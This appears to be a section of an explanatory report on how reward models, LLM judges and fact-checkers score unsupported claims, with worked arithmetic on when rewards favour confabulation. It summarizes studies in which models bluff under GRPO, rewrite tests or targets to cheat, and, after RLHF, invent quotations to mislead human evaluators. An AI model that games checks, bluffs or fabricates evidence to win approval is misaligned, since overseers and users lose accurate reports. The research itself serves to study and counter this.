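
| Grader | Works from | Possible results | Result for "9 March" | Separate category for "unsupported"? |
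|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison (SimpleQA) | Question, answer, reference answer | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | Correct or incorrect, depending on the reference; no grade without one | No |
| Reward model | Question, answer | One number | Much the same number as for 22 October | No |
| LLM judge, general rubric | Question, answer, criteria | Score or preference | Probably full credit, unless the judge happens to doubt it | No |
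| LLM judge, *FindLink* rubric | As above, plus a fixed body of evidence | 0 to 5 | Normally 2 at most | Shared with contradicted claims |
| Checker with search (SAFE) | Each claim, search results | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Not supported | Shared with false claims |
| PolitiFact | The speaker's evidence, documents, experts | Six ratings, True to Pants on Fire | False | No |
| Snopes | Much the same | True to False, plus special labels | Unproven | Yes |

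Of these, only Snopes separates unproven claims from false ones. The *FindLink* rubric and SAFE treat the two alike, much as CBS News did with its label "False/not supported". Graders without a category for unproven claims handle them in different ways. PolitiFact rules against a speaker who can't produce evidence, whereas a judge that deducts marks only for errors it recognises credits every claim it can't fault. In effect, the burden of proof then falls on the judge. How much that matters depends on how many errors such judges recognise.

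### How many errors do reward models catch?

Malik and colleagues built a test that addresses this question directly. Its factuality section has 475 questions that real users asked a chatbot, each with one accurate answer and three that contain errors. The grader passes if it scores the accurate answer highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

The errors can be hard to spot. One question is about the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. A rejected answer describes Test cricket correctly at first but then adds a 90-minute time limit per innings, which doesn't exist. Another includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

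Among the leading graders the researchers list, factuality scores ranged from 67% to 87%, which means the graders ranked an answer with a factual error first between about one time in eight and one time in three. A language model specially trained to judge scored highest, and a small reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 85%. Among general-purpose models used as judges, Claude Opus 4 scored 83%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67%. All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since replaced many of them, so current judges probably catch more errors.

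The choice of training data made a large difference. The researchers trained reward models from five small language models, using two public preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. All five Tulu versions scored between 8 and 13 points higher on factuality than their Skywork counterparts, but the Skywork versions were better at detecting off-topic answers. For example, when both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Skywork version scored 92% on staying on topic and 63% on factuality, while the Tulu version scored 76% and 75%. A developer who compared only average scores across skills could easily choose the reward model that is worse at detecting false claims.

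The test contains two kinds of wrong answer. Some came from models that the researchers had told to insert subtle errors, and others were mistakes that models made unprompted. The reward models had more trouble catching the unprompted errors. This makes sense, because a model told to invent a mistake may produce something implausible, whereas an unprompted mistake is something the model rated as likely. Reward models start out as language models too, so they may well rate the same things as likely. They also slightly favour text written by the model they were built from. More than half of the test cases use deliberate errors, so the published scores probably overstate how well these graders handle ordinary confabulation.

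The researchers' method for deciding which answers were accurate also makes the graders look more reliable than they are. GPT-4o sorted the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of cases where the two disagreed. They spot-checked the rest. Dropping the disagreements is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it also removes many of the hard ones, and a false answer that both models judged accurate would count as accurate. Two language models could agree on a claim like the Aldersby date without either having any information about it.

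Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73% as a grader, even though it had agreed with the label on every question that survived the filter. As a filter, it had to pick the most accurate answer. As a grader, it had to pick the best answer or rate each one from 1 to 10, and the researchers reported whichever method worked better for each model. Some of the lost marks may come from ties, since LLM judges often gave several answers the same rating. But the gap also suggests that a judge can detect an error when asked about accuracy and still not penalize it when asked about quality.

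### What a wrong fact costs, and what confidence earns

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured how heavily an LLM judge weighs an error against other faults. The researchers took one model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They altered the answers in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by replacing "always" with "never".

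| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Made the wording bland and repetitive | 8% |
| Changed one important fact | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Made the tone sarcastic | 96% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a long answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful, whereas sarcasm spoils every sentence. But the judge lowered scores almost five times as much for brevity as for error, even though its rubric listed correctness first and included a note that short answers typically score higher on correctness. In a separate analysis across four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score and 0.88 with the correctness score.

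A confident tone can also raise a summary's grade. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content, then rewrote one of each pair to sound more assertive without changing its facts. The models had the source document, so they could have checked that the rewrite added nothing. When asked only to choose the better summary, they favored the assertive version by 4 to 11 percentage points more than before. The increase was 8 to 14 points when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that an assertive tone raises a judge's rating on several criteria at once.

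A different procedure nearly removed the effect. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and then scored from the notes alone. The assertive version then gained at most 2 points. Some of the improvement comes from the judge declaring far more ties, which was the right verdict for summaries with the same content. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the result may not hold for the best current judges. The procedure resembles PolitiFact's, where writers have to assemble the evidence before anybody settles on a rating. It helps only if there is evidence to quote. A judge given only the sentence about the Aldersby fire would still have no source for the date, however careful its notes.

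Labels that don't describe an answer's content can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They told the judge that one answer came from an expert and the other from an unknown source, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when it had the unknown-source label. Dates had a bigger effect on GPT-4o, which picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% when the dates were swapped. With the same date labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first answer 58% and 42% of the time.

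With only 100 pairs, the smallest differences in the paper, of 3 or 4 points, could easily be chance. The larger ones are less likely to be. The judges also had to give a reason for each choice. They praised qualities such as clarity and completeness but never mentioned a label, so their reasons would not show a reader whether the label had helped an unsupported claim win.

### Do invented references help an answer?

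The most obvious way to make an unsupported claim look supported is to add a reference. The model could write, "The Corn Exchange burned down on 9 March 1871 (*Aldersby Herald*, 10 March 1871, p. 2)", even if no such page existed. An editor would ask to see the page, but most of the LLM judges in these experiments had no way to request it.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding an invented reference to an answer changes the verdicts of six AI judges. For each of 150 pairs of answers, the researchers recorded each judge's choice, had a language model invent a reference for one answer, and asked the judge again. In one example, a wrong answer, that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, cites page 143 of an imaginary textbook on comparing decimals. A judge's verdict can also vary when the answers stay the same, so the researchers measured how often each judge repeated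 its verdict on unchanged pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% |
| Qwen2 | 90% | 78% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86% | 85% |

Invented references clearly swayed ChatGPT but had almost no effect on GPT-4-Turbo beyond its usual inconsistency. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did. In their worked examples, Ye and colleagues describe judges openly preferring an answer because it had a citation. But the percentages count all changes of verdict, including any where a judge turned against an answer because of its reference. A judge might do that if its rubric discourages padding. Feuer and colleagues, for example, used a rubric saying that answers should not include unnecessary details.

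The evidence from newer models comes from an experiment in which they responded to claims instead of grading answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Some claims had no citation, some had a real one and some a fabricated one. A separate model, told whether each claim was true, marked the responses as hallucinated or not.

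All seven models made more errors on true claims with a fabricated citation than on true claims without one. The increase was 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Khurana and colleagues call this combination the worst condition for every model. That doesn't quite fit their baseline results, since Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims with no citation and 24% of true claims with a fabricated one.

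They describe the models as giving in to the authority of the citation, but the results on false claims suggest otherwise for three of them. When a fabricated citation was attached, the error rates of Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini on false claims fell by 7 to 14 points. A model that trusted citations would have accepted more false claims. These three seem to have become more likely to reject claims in general, which helped when the claim was false and hurt when it was true. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini got worse on both, by up to 5 points on false claims, and DeepSeek hardly changed.

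Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. "Real" here means only that the publication exists. The researchers deliberately took half of the citations from a different field than the claim's, and all the real citations for general-knowledge claims came from papers in law, science or medicine. Citing a medical journal for a fact about a film star is some reason for caution, but not for rejecting the fact. The prestige of the publication made no consistent difference, and an invented article in a minor journal had about as much influence as one in *Nature*.

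These results conflict less than they appear to. Almost none of these models could open the reference, so they could react only to its appearance, which can suggest scholarship, padding or forgery. The reaction seems to depend on the model, the instructions and the format. The difference in quality between the competing answers may also matter. Ye and colleagues found more bias on general chat questions than on mathematics and science questions, and they suggest that superficial features affect the result less when one answer is clearly better.

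Researchers could settle this by giving the same current judges the same claims with no reference, a real source that supports the claim, a real source that doesn't, and an invented source. Each judge would grade once with access to the sources and once without, and the researchers would report the direction of every change in score. A judge that verifies should raise its score only for the source that supports the claim. If the scores without access are higher or lower by the same amount for all three kinds of reference than with no reference, the judge is responding to the presence of a citation rather than the content of the source.

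Repeating the test with slightly different prompts wouldn't be enough, because a judge that always trusts a neat reference would also give consistent results. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, rewording the judges' instructions left between 84% and 99% of their choices between cited answers unchanged, which is reassuring only about consistency. Chehbouni and colleagues also distinguish reliability (a measurement gives stable results) from validity (it measures what it should).

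### Do human raters who don't check do better?

Developers often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this agreement is only useful if the human ratings were sound, which they doubt. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language research, which found vague instructions and little agreement on what the criteria meant. If raters credited an exact date because it looked well researched, a judge that agrees with them will credit it too.

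Human raters do seem to have one advantage over LLM judges. Tapwal and colleagues cite Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) as finding that LLM judges penalise expressions of uncertainty and that humans don't. A human rater might therefore grade "probably in the spring of 1871" less harshly, and that could be the most that the evidence supports.

A table in Feuer and colleagues allows a rough comparison. It shows how the scores of eight leading 2024 models correlated across four tests. Two of the tests, HELM and LiveBench, use questions with known answers. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers, without having to check either. Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge.

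| | Correlation with HELM | Correlation with LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| LLM judge (Arena-Hard-Auto) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

By this measure the visitors did somewhat better than the judge. But there were only eight models, and HELM and LiveBench also test reasoning and other skills, so we can learn little from the figures about single facts. The visitors also chose their own questions, and some presumably knew the answers already. Relevant knowledge helps, as it did for the crowd that rated news articles. A visitor who lived in Aldersby might know when the corn exchange burned down, but most visitors would be choosing between two dates that sound equally plausible.

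## When does a reward make confabulation pay?

A grader who mistakes a guess for a fact once does little harm. In training, though, graders score thousands of answers, and the training procedure makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. The effect therefore depends on whether guessing the date of the Aldersby fire scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Aldersby and the arithmetic below are invented for illustration.

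### What a guess earns

Suppose a language model names a date that is true with probability p. The grader accepts every true date and catches a false one with probability d. An accepted date earns 1 point, a caught one costs L points, and abstaining earns t. The date can be true (probability p), false but accepted (probability (1 − p)(1 − d)), or false and caught (probability (1 − p)d). Weighting the points by these probabilities gives

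average reward for naming a date = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L)

In the shorter form on the right, the model starts with one point and loses 1 + L whenever its date is false and the error is caught.

Now suppose the model has learned that the fire broke out on one of five market days and picks one of them, so p = 0.2. The grader catches a quarter of false dates (d = 0.25) and doesn't penalise them (L = 0). The model is caught in 20% of its answers, so naming a date earns 0.8 on average, even though the date is wrong four times out of five. Abstaining is better only if its reward, t, is above 0.8. If abstaining earns nothing, it is better only when L exceeds 4. If the grader caught every false date, a penalty above 0.25 would be enough.

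| False dates caught | Average reward for guessing, no penalty | Penalty needed if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | More than 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 | More than 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.80 | More than 4 |
| 5% | 0.96 | More than 24 |
| 0% | 1.00 | No penalty is enough |

With a weak grader, knowledge makes little difference to the reward. When d = 0.25 and there is no penalty, a model that picks at random from all 365 days earns 0.75, one that picks from five market days earns 0.8, and one that knows the date earns 1.

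*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) covers the case in the last row of the table for AI agents that report on their own work. In its model, if nobody verifies the outcome, any positive bonus for a reported success makes reporting success the agent's best choice, whatever actually happened.

A heavy penalty also discourages true claims if the grader sometimes rejects them. If L = 4 and the grader rejects a quarter of all dates, true or false, the average reward for giving a date is −0.25, even when the model knows the date. The model would then do best to always abstain.

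### Better knowledge or better persuasion

Training changes a model gradually, so it also matters how much each small change raises the reward. In the example with five market days, if the model becomes better informed and p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the average reward rises from 0.8 to 0.825, a gain of 0.025. If the model instead becomes more convincing, so that the grader catches fewer of its false dates and d falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the average reward rises to 0.88. That gain of 0.08 is more than three times as large.

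A small increase in p raises the expected reward by d(1 + L) per unit, and a small decrease in d raises it by (1 − p)(1 + L). Persuasion therefore raises the reward more than knowledge does whenever 1 − p is greater than d, meaning that the model's error rate exceeds the share of errors the grader catches. The penalty multiplies both gains equally, so raising it doesn't change which one is larger, but catching more errors can. If the grader caught 90% of false dates, the same improvement in knowledge would raise the expected reward by 0.09, and the same improvement in persuasion would raise it by 0.08.

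A model could lower d by giving an exact day, sounding certain or inventing a newspaper reference, if the grader responds to such things. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because rewarding convincing wordings in training makes them more common. If the model has no access to any record of the fire, it can't raise p, so it can increase its reward only by being more persuasive. One weakness of comparing equal changes in p and d is that they may not be equally easy to learn. Raising p may be easier when the facts are easy to learn or the grader is hard to fool.

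Wang and Huang (2026) make a similar but more general argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They start from a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model, an answer has several qualities, the grader measures only some of them, and the AI has limited effort to divide among them all. They prove that the AI will put too little effort into the qualities the grader doesn't measure.

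Suppose a developer cares equally about truth and plausibility, but the grader measures only plausibility. Suppose also that the AI's behaviour follows the grader's score and the developer's real aims in equal parts. In Wang and Huang's formula, plausibility keeps its full weight and truth keeps half of its weight. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the AI puts 80% of its effort into plausibility and 20% into truth, though an even split would serve the developer best.

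Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is structurally inevitable and that developers can't fix it, but their proof supports a weaker claim. It assumes that effort to improve one quality doesn't improve another, yet knowing the facts also makes an answer more plausible to any grader who knows some of them. That overlap is why better knowledge earned 0.025 in the example instead of nothing. The proof also doesn't show that the shortfall must be large, and a developer can reduce it by measuring truth more directly.

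### Paying only for accepted evidence

A developer could instead give no reward for a bare claim. To earn its point, the model has to attach evidence that the grader accepts, such as a page of the local newspaper. Suppose the model finds sound evidence 20% of the time and otherwise attaches something worthless, which the grader accepts with probability e. With no penalty, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.8e.

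If only 5% of bad evidence passes, the average reward is 0.24. Finding sound evidence 30% of the time instead of 20% now adds 0.095, nearly four times what the same improvement in knowledge added before. But making bad evidence more convincing still raises the reward. If its pass rate rises from 5% to 15%, the model gains 0.08, the same as it gained from persuasion under the old rule. If the grader accepts three-quarters of bad evidence, the average reward is back at 0.8. The new rule is therefore weak when bad evidence often passes, which may be the case with an LLM judge that can't open the references it sees.

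The rule also has a drawback, because it gives no reward to a model that correctly remembers 9 March but can't produce the newspaper, much as PolitiFact gives no benefit of the doubt to a politician without evidence.

### When does training teach a model to bluff?

This arithmetic assumes that training leads to whatever behavior gets the highest average reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested when this assumption holds. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If the model answers BUGGY, it has to give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check by running the function. Tests can't confirm a CORRECT answer in the same way, because a function that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one.

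Answering BUGGY earns a reward of r if the accompanying counterexample works and nothing if it fails. Answering CORRECT earns b without any check. On a buggy function, CORRECT is therefore a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns r only if it succeeds.

The researchers used a common training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, in this case eight, and the method makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, the bluffs come out ahead on average if b is greater than r times the attempts' success rate. The comparison depends on a single number, which might be called the honesty ratio:

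honesty ratio = success rate of honest attempts × r ÷ b

Honest attempts earn more than bluffs when the ratio of their average reward to b, the reward for a bluff, is above 1. For instance, if b is 0.6 and honest attempts succeed 77% of the time, setting r to 0.97 makes an honest attempt worth about 0.75 on average, a ratio of 1.25. Setting r to 0.62 makes it worth 0.48, a ratio of 0.8, so bluffs earn more.

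Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language, in place of Python. The model gets some facts and rules and outputs "derivable" if a goal follows from them or "underivable" if it doesn't. It can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the uncheckable verdict on code.

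Honesty here means the share of underivable goals that the model calls underivable. A 3-billion-parameter model started at about 99% on the easier version of the task, whose proofs are two levels deep. The "lottery" rows in the table come from a control experiment.

| Honesty ratio at the start | Reward for honest attempts | Runs | Honest after 40 steps | Honest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
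| 0.80 | Checker | 3 | 1–2% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Checker | 4 | 47–61% | 68–85% |
| 0.95 | Lottery | 4 | 12–48% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | Checker | 2 | 84–94% | 94–96% |
| 1.07 | Lottery | 1 | 90% | 87% |
| 3.00 | Checker | 1 | 99% | 100% |

The researchers tried seven combinations of model and task, including one that gave the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know" to school mathematics questions. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they define as falling to 20% honesty or less. Most runs that started below 1 collapsed, but some recovered.

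### Why a checker beats a lottery

The lottery rewards honest attempts at random, whether or not they are valid, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. At the start of training, the average reward for an attempt is therefore the same as under the checker, but the lottery gives no extra reward for better attempts.

At a ratio of 0.95, bluffs initially earn slightly more, so honest attempts become rarer under both rewards. Under the checker, the remaining attempts also get better, because only valid ones earn anything. In the four checked runs, the success rate rose from 77% to 86–87%, which lifted the ratio to 1.06–1.07 while the model was still making enough attempts to learn from. If the model stops making honest attempts before they are good enough to earn more than bluffs, it doesn't start making them again.

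The model could also have raised its success rate by attempting only easy goals. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this by comparing each attempt with the original model's success on the same goal. Choosing easier goals accounted for about 1 point of the 12-point improvement, and better attempts accounted for the other 11.

For the harder Datalog task at a ratio of 0.92, a forecast recorded before the runs finished gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered fully, though they ended at 20–47% honesty. All three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

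Like the lottery, a grader that judges evidence by its appearance gives sound evidence no more reward than bad evidence that looks equally good. But it does reward appearance, which the lottery doesn't, so the model has an incentive to make its evidence look better.

### The early dip and the ceiling

For honesty to rise from the start of training, the ratio must be more than slightly above 1. Half the functions in the code task are correct, and training on them makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT on buggy functions too. In Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller formula, a training step increases honesty only if the ratio exceeds 1 + κ, where κ measures this effect. The formula also gives more weight to the success rate on functions where the model's verdict still varies.

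The pull away from honesty fades once the model reliably recognises correct functions. If all eight answers in a group say CORRECT, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. Until then, honesty can fall a long way. On code, 1 + κ started at about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that one model called buggy fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. The other model's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

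When the researchers trained the first model on buggy functions alone, the dip disappeared. After ten steps it called 92% of buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% in the mixed training. But by step 30 it no longer called any correct function correct.

Factual questions may have a similar structure. If a model knows the answers to most of its training questions, it will usually be right when it names a date, and the habit of naming one could carry over to questions about the Aldersby fire, though nobody tested that here.

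Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high also backfires. At a ratio of 3, the two code models ended up catching 93% and 87% of buggy functions, but the share of correct functions they called correct fell from 80% to 45% and from 74% to 52%. Inventing a bug in a correct function never earned a reward, but the tendency to answer BUGGY spread from the functions where that answer was rewarded. At a ratio of 2, both models judged correct functions about as well after training as before. Bottman and Oblomkov had measured how strongly each kind of function influenced the other, which put the ceiling for the ratio at about 2.15–2.2.

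They suggest rewarding checked answers generously at first, then reducing the reward once the model has improved. On the harder Datalog task, they first rewarded only valid proofs and lists, then switched to reward levels that had been too low for the untrained model. Three runs ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% without the first stage.

That first stage is a real example of rewarding only accepted evidence, with a checker that never accepts bad evidence. Models stayed 90–99.5% honest under it in both versions of the Datalog task. The same rule would work less well on code. CORRECT is the right answer for half the functions, but it would get no reward because nobody can attach a certificate to it.

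### Did the bluffing models still know the truth?

A model that calls every goal derivable might have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a question). They fitted the probe before the reward training and left it unchanged afterwards.

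In ten collapsed models, the probe still gave a derivable goal a higher score than an underivable one in 92–99% of random pairs. But the scores of underivable goals had all shifted upwards, so with its original cutoff the probe now labelled 55–98% of them derivable, as the models did. The researchers call this behaviour bluffing because the models still encoded the difference internally even though their answers no longer reflected it.

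The probe result applies only to models that could distinguish the answers internally but stopped showing the difference in their output. A model that was never given a record of the Aldersby fire contains no information about when the fire happened for a probe to find.

The experiments are also narrow. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps on logic puzzles, short functions and school mathematics. Many conditions had only one run, and the threshold for code could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2. The researchers left out the step in standard GRPO that divides each group's scores by their spread, and they calculate that including it would move the threshold.

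### Why a reward for bluffing doesn't always produce it

Training can reinforce only the answers a model produces, so a bluff that never appears among the samples won't be reinforced, however high its reward would have been.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. Cheating earned full reward, but only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to do it, while the others got better at the puzzle.

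The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Because they kept every solution that passed the test, about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. In later reward training, with the same reward for every model, two of the larger models reached cheating rates of 80–90%. Two smaller ones stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

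Training has few chances to reinforce a behaviour that a model rarely produces, but this offers less protection against confabulation because plausible guesses are common. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, and rewarding any of them would have reinforced guessing.

Even so, the starting rate doesn't determine the outcome. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analysed 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had loopholes, and recorded when at least half of a model's answers were cheats. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled for each and chance all affected the timing. The researchers could train for 96.6% longer before cheating took over by choosing a better order for the same problems, but this didn't prevent it.

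*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when a grader that accepts some errors makes a model worse. Training can increase the total number of accepted answers, which raises correctness, but it can also increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness falls when the second effect is larger. In simulations where errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

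The researchers also trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier digits were wrong. Before the reward training, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers the grader would accept, and answers it would reject. After the reward training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, and 2.2% of the answers were correct.

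Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't detect this problem from the training record alone, because the same answers would get the same scores whether every accepted answer was correct or most were wrong. A developer whose only evidence is a rising score from a plausibility grader can't tell whether the model is learning facts or learning to sound right.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why the size of a reward may not determine behaviour. Its game-theoretic model describes an AI that can't tell approval from accuracy and learns only from feedback on its own answers. If an invented answer wins approval, the feedback confirms the AI's mistaken picture of what users want. Depending on the rewards, the AI may settle on inventing answers or keep switching between good and bad behaviour. The theory relies on treating a language model as an agent with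 beliefs about its environment. In the results on bluffing, comparing the scores in each group is enough to explain a sudden collapse without that assumption.

### How much checking is enough?

Another reward or penalty can discourage bluffing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using a model that could pass programming problems by supplying its own fake test. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were cheats. An answer that passed earned 3.5 points, and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. If a more thorough check caught a cheat, that answer's score dropped to −2.5.

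Checking a third of the passing answers at random barely helped. Cheats still made up 46–56% of answers late in training, compared with 53% when nobody checked. This may be because a cheat with a one-in-three chance of being caught still scores about 1.5 points on average, three times as much as an honest failure. By that calculation, the researchers would have had to check more than half of the passing answers to make cheating score worse than failing honestly.

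GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so an undetected cheat gains most when few of the others pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs, and they needed only about half as many checks. They also used the model's state at the start of a run to calculate whether a checking scheme would push the model towards or away from cheating. The predicted direction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction beforehand.

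Targeting couldn't make up for very little checking or for a weak penalty. When a tenth of passing answers were checked, 40–45% of answers were still cheats late in training. In a similar test that scored caught cheats as ordinary failures, 46% were cheats. The models were again small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and each run lasted only 40 steps.

Partial checking also worked for Moya and colleagues. With a correction based on checks of a quarter of the accepted answers, their digit-replacing model reached 95.2% correctness, close to the 97.2% when they checked all of them.

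In both studies the extra check was reliable and easy to run, but to check the Aldersby date, somebody would have to visit the county archive. Asking another grader whether the date sounds right would not be a substitute, because it may well make the same errors as the first. Li and colleagues warn that if the stronger check misses some kinds of error, training will push the model towards those instead.

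## Have models trained on approval learned to confabulate convincingly?

Training on approval could change a model's false claims in three ways. The model might make more of them, or make the same number but word them so that fewer readers notice they are false. Its claims might also come to depend less on what it knows, so that it gives a date for the Aldersby fire as readily without the newspaper as with it. An experiment can find one of these changes without the others. Models also confabulate before reward training, so researchers have to measure the same model before and after it.

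### Do readers approve more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the best-known experiments with human readers. In two of them, a small language model read a question about a long passage, chose between a right and a wrong answer, and argued for its choice. They trained it with RLHF, using a different reward model in each experiment. One imitated people who had judged arguments of this kind, and the other had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. In a third experiment, another small model wrote Python programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests. That reward imitated the human evaluators, who typically tried two or three simple tests of their own.

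The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Approval of wrong answers before training | Approval of wrong answers after training |
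|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

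The figures for wrong answers cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Since each passage question had only two possible answers, both versions must have picked the same wrong one. The increase of about 24 points therefore comes from the arguments, apart from any chance differences between evaluators. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the experiment. The programming result is the weakest, because with ten evaluators it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

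Both versions of the model invented evidence. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. When asked what would happen if money moved to open-access journals, the earlier version gave loose reasoning for a wrong answer, while the trained version backed the same answer with what looked like quotations, with researchers' names, dates and sums in billions of dollars. One evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a reader who looks them up.

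The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read than the earlier version's, and some passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reward training in general.

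### What changed when the model could read the whole story?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for the passage experiments and found that, during training, it cut off each story after about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story.

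A model in that position can only guess an answer and argue for it. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the language model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to 50%, so most of the improvement depended on having the full story.

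In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long articles either. They added that developers without the resources of the largest labs may have to truncate long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither decision.

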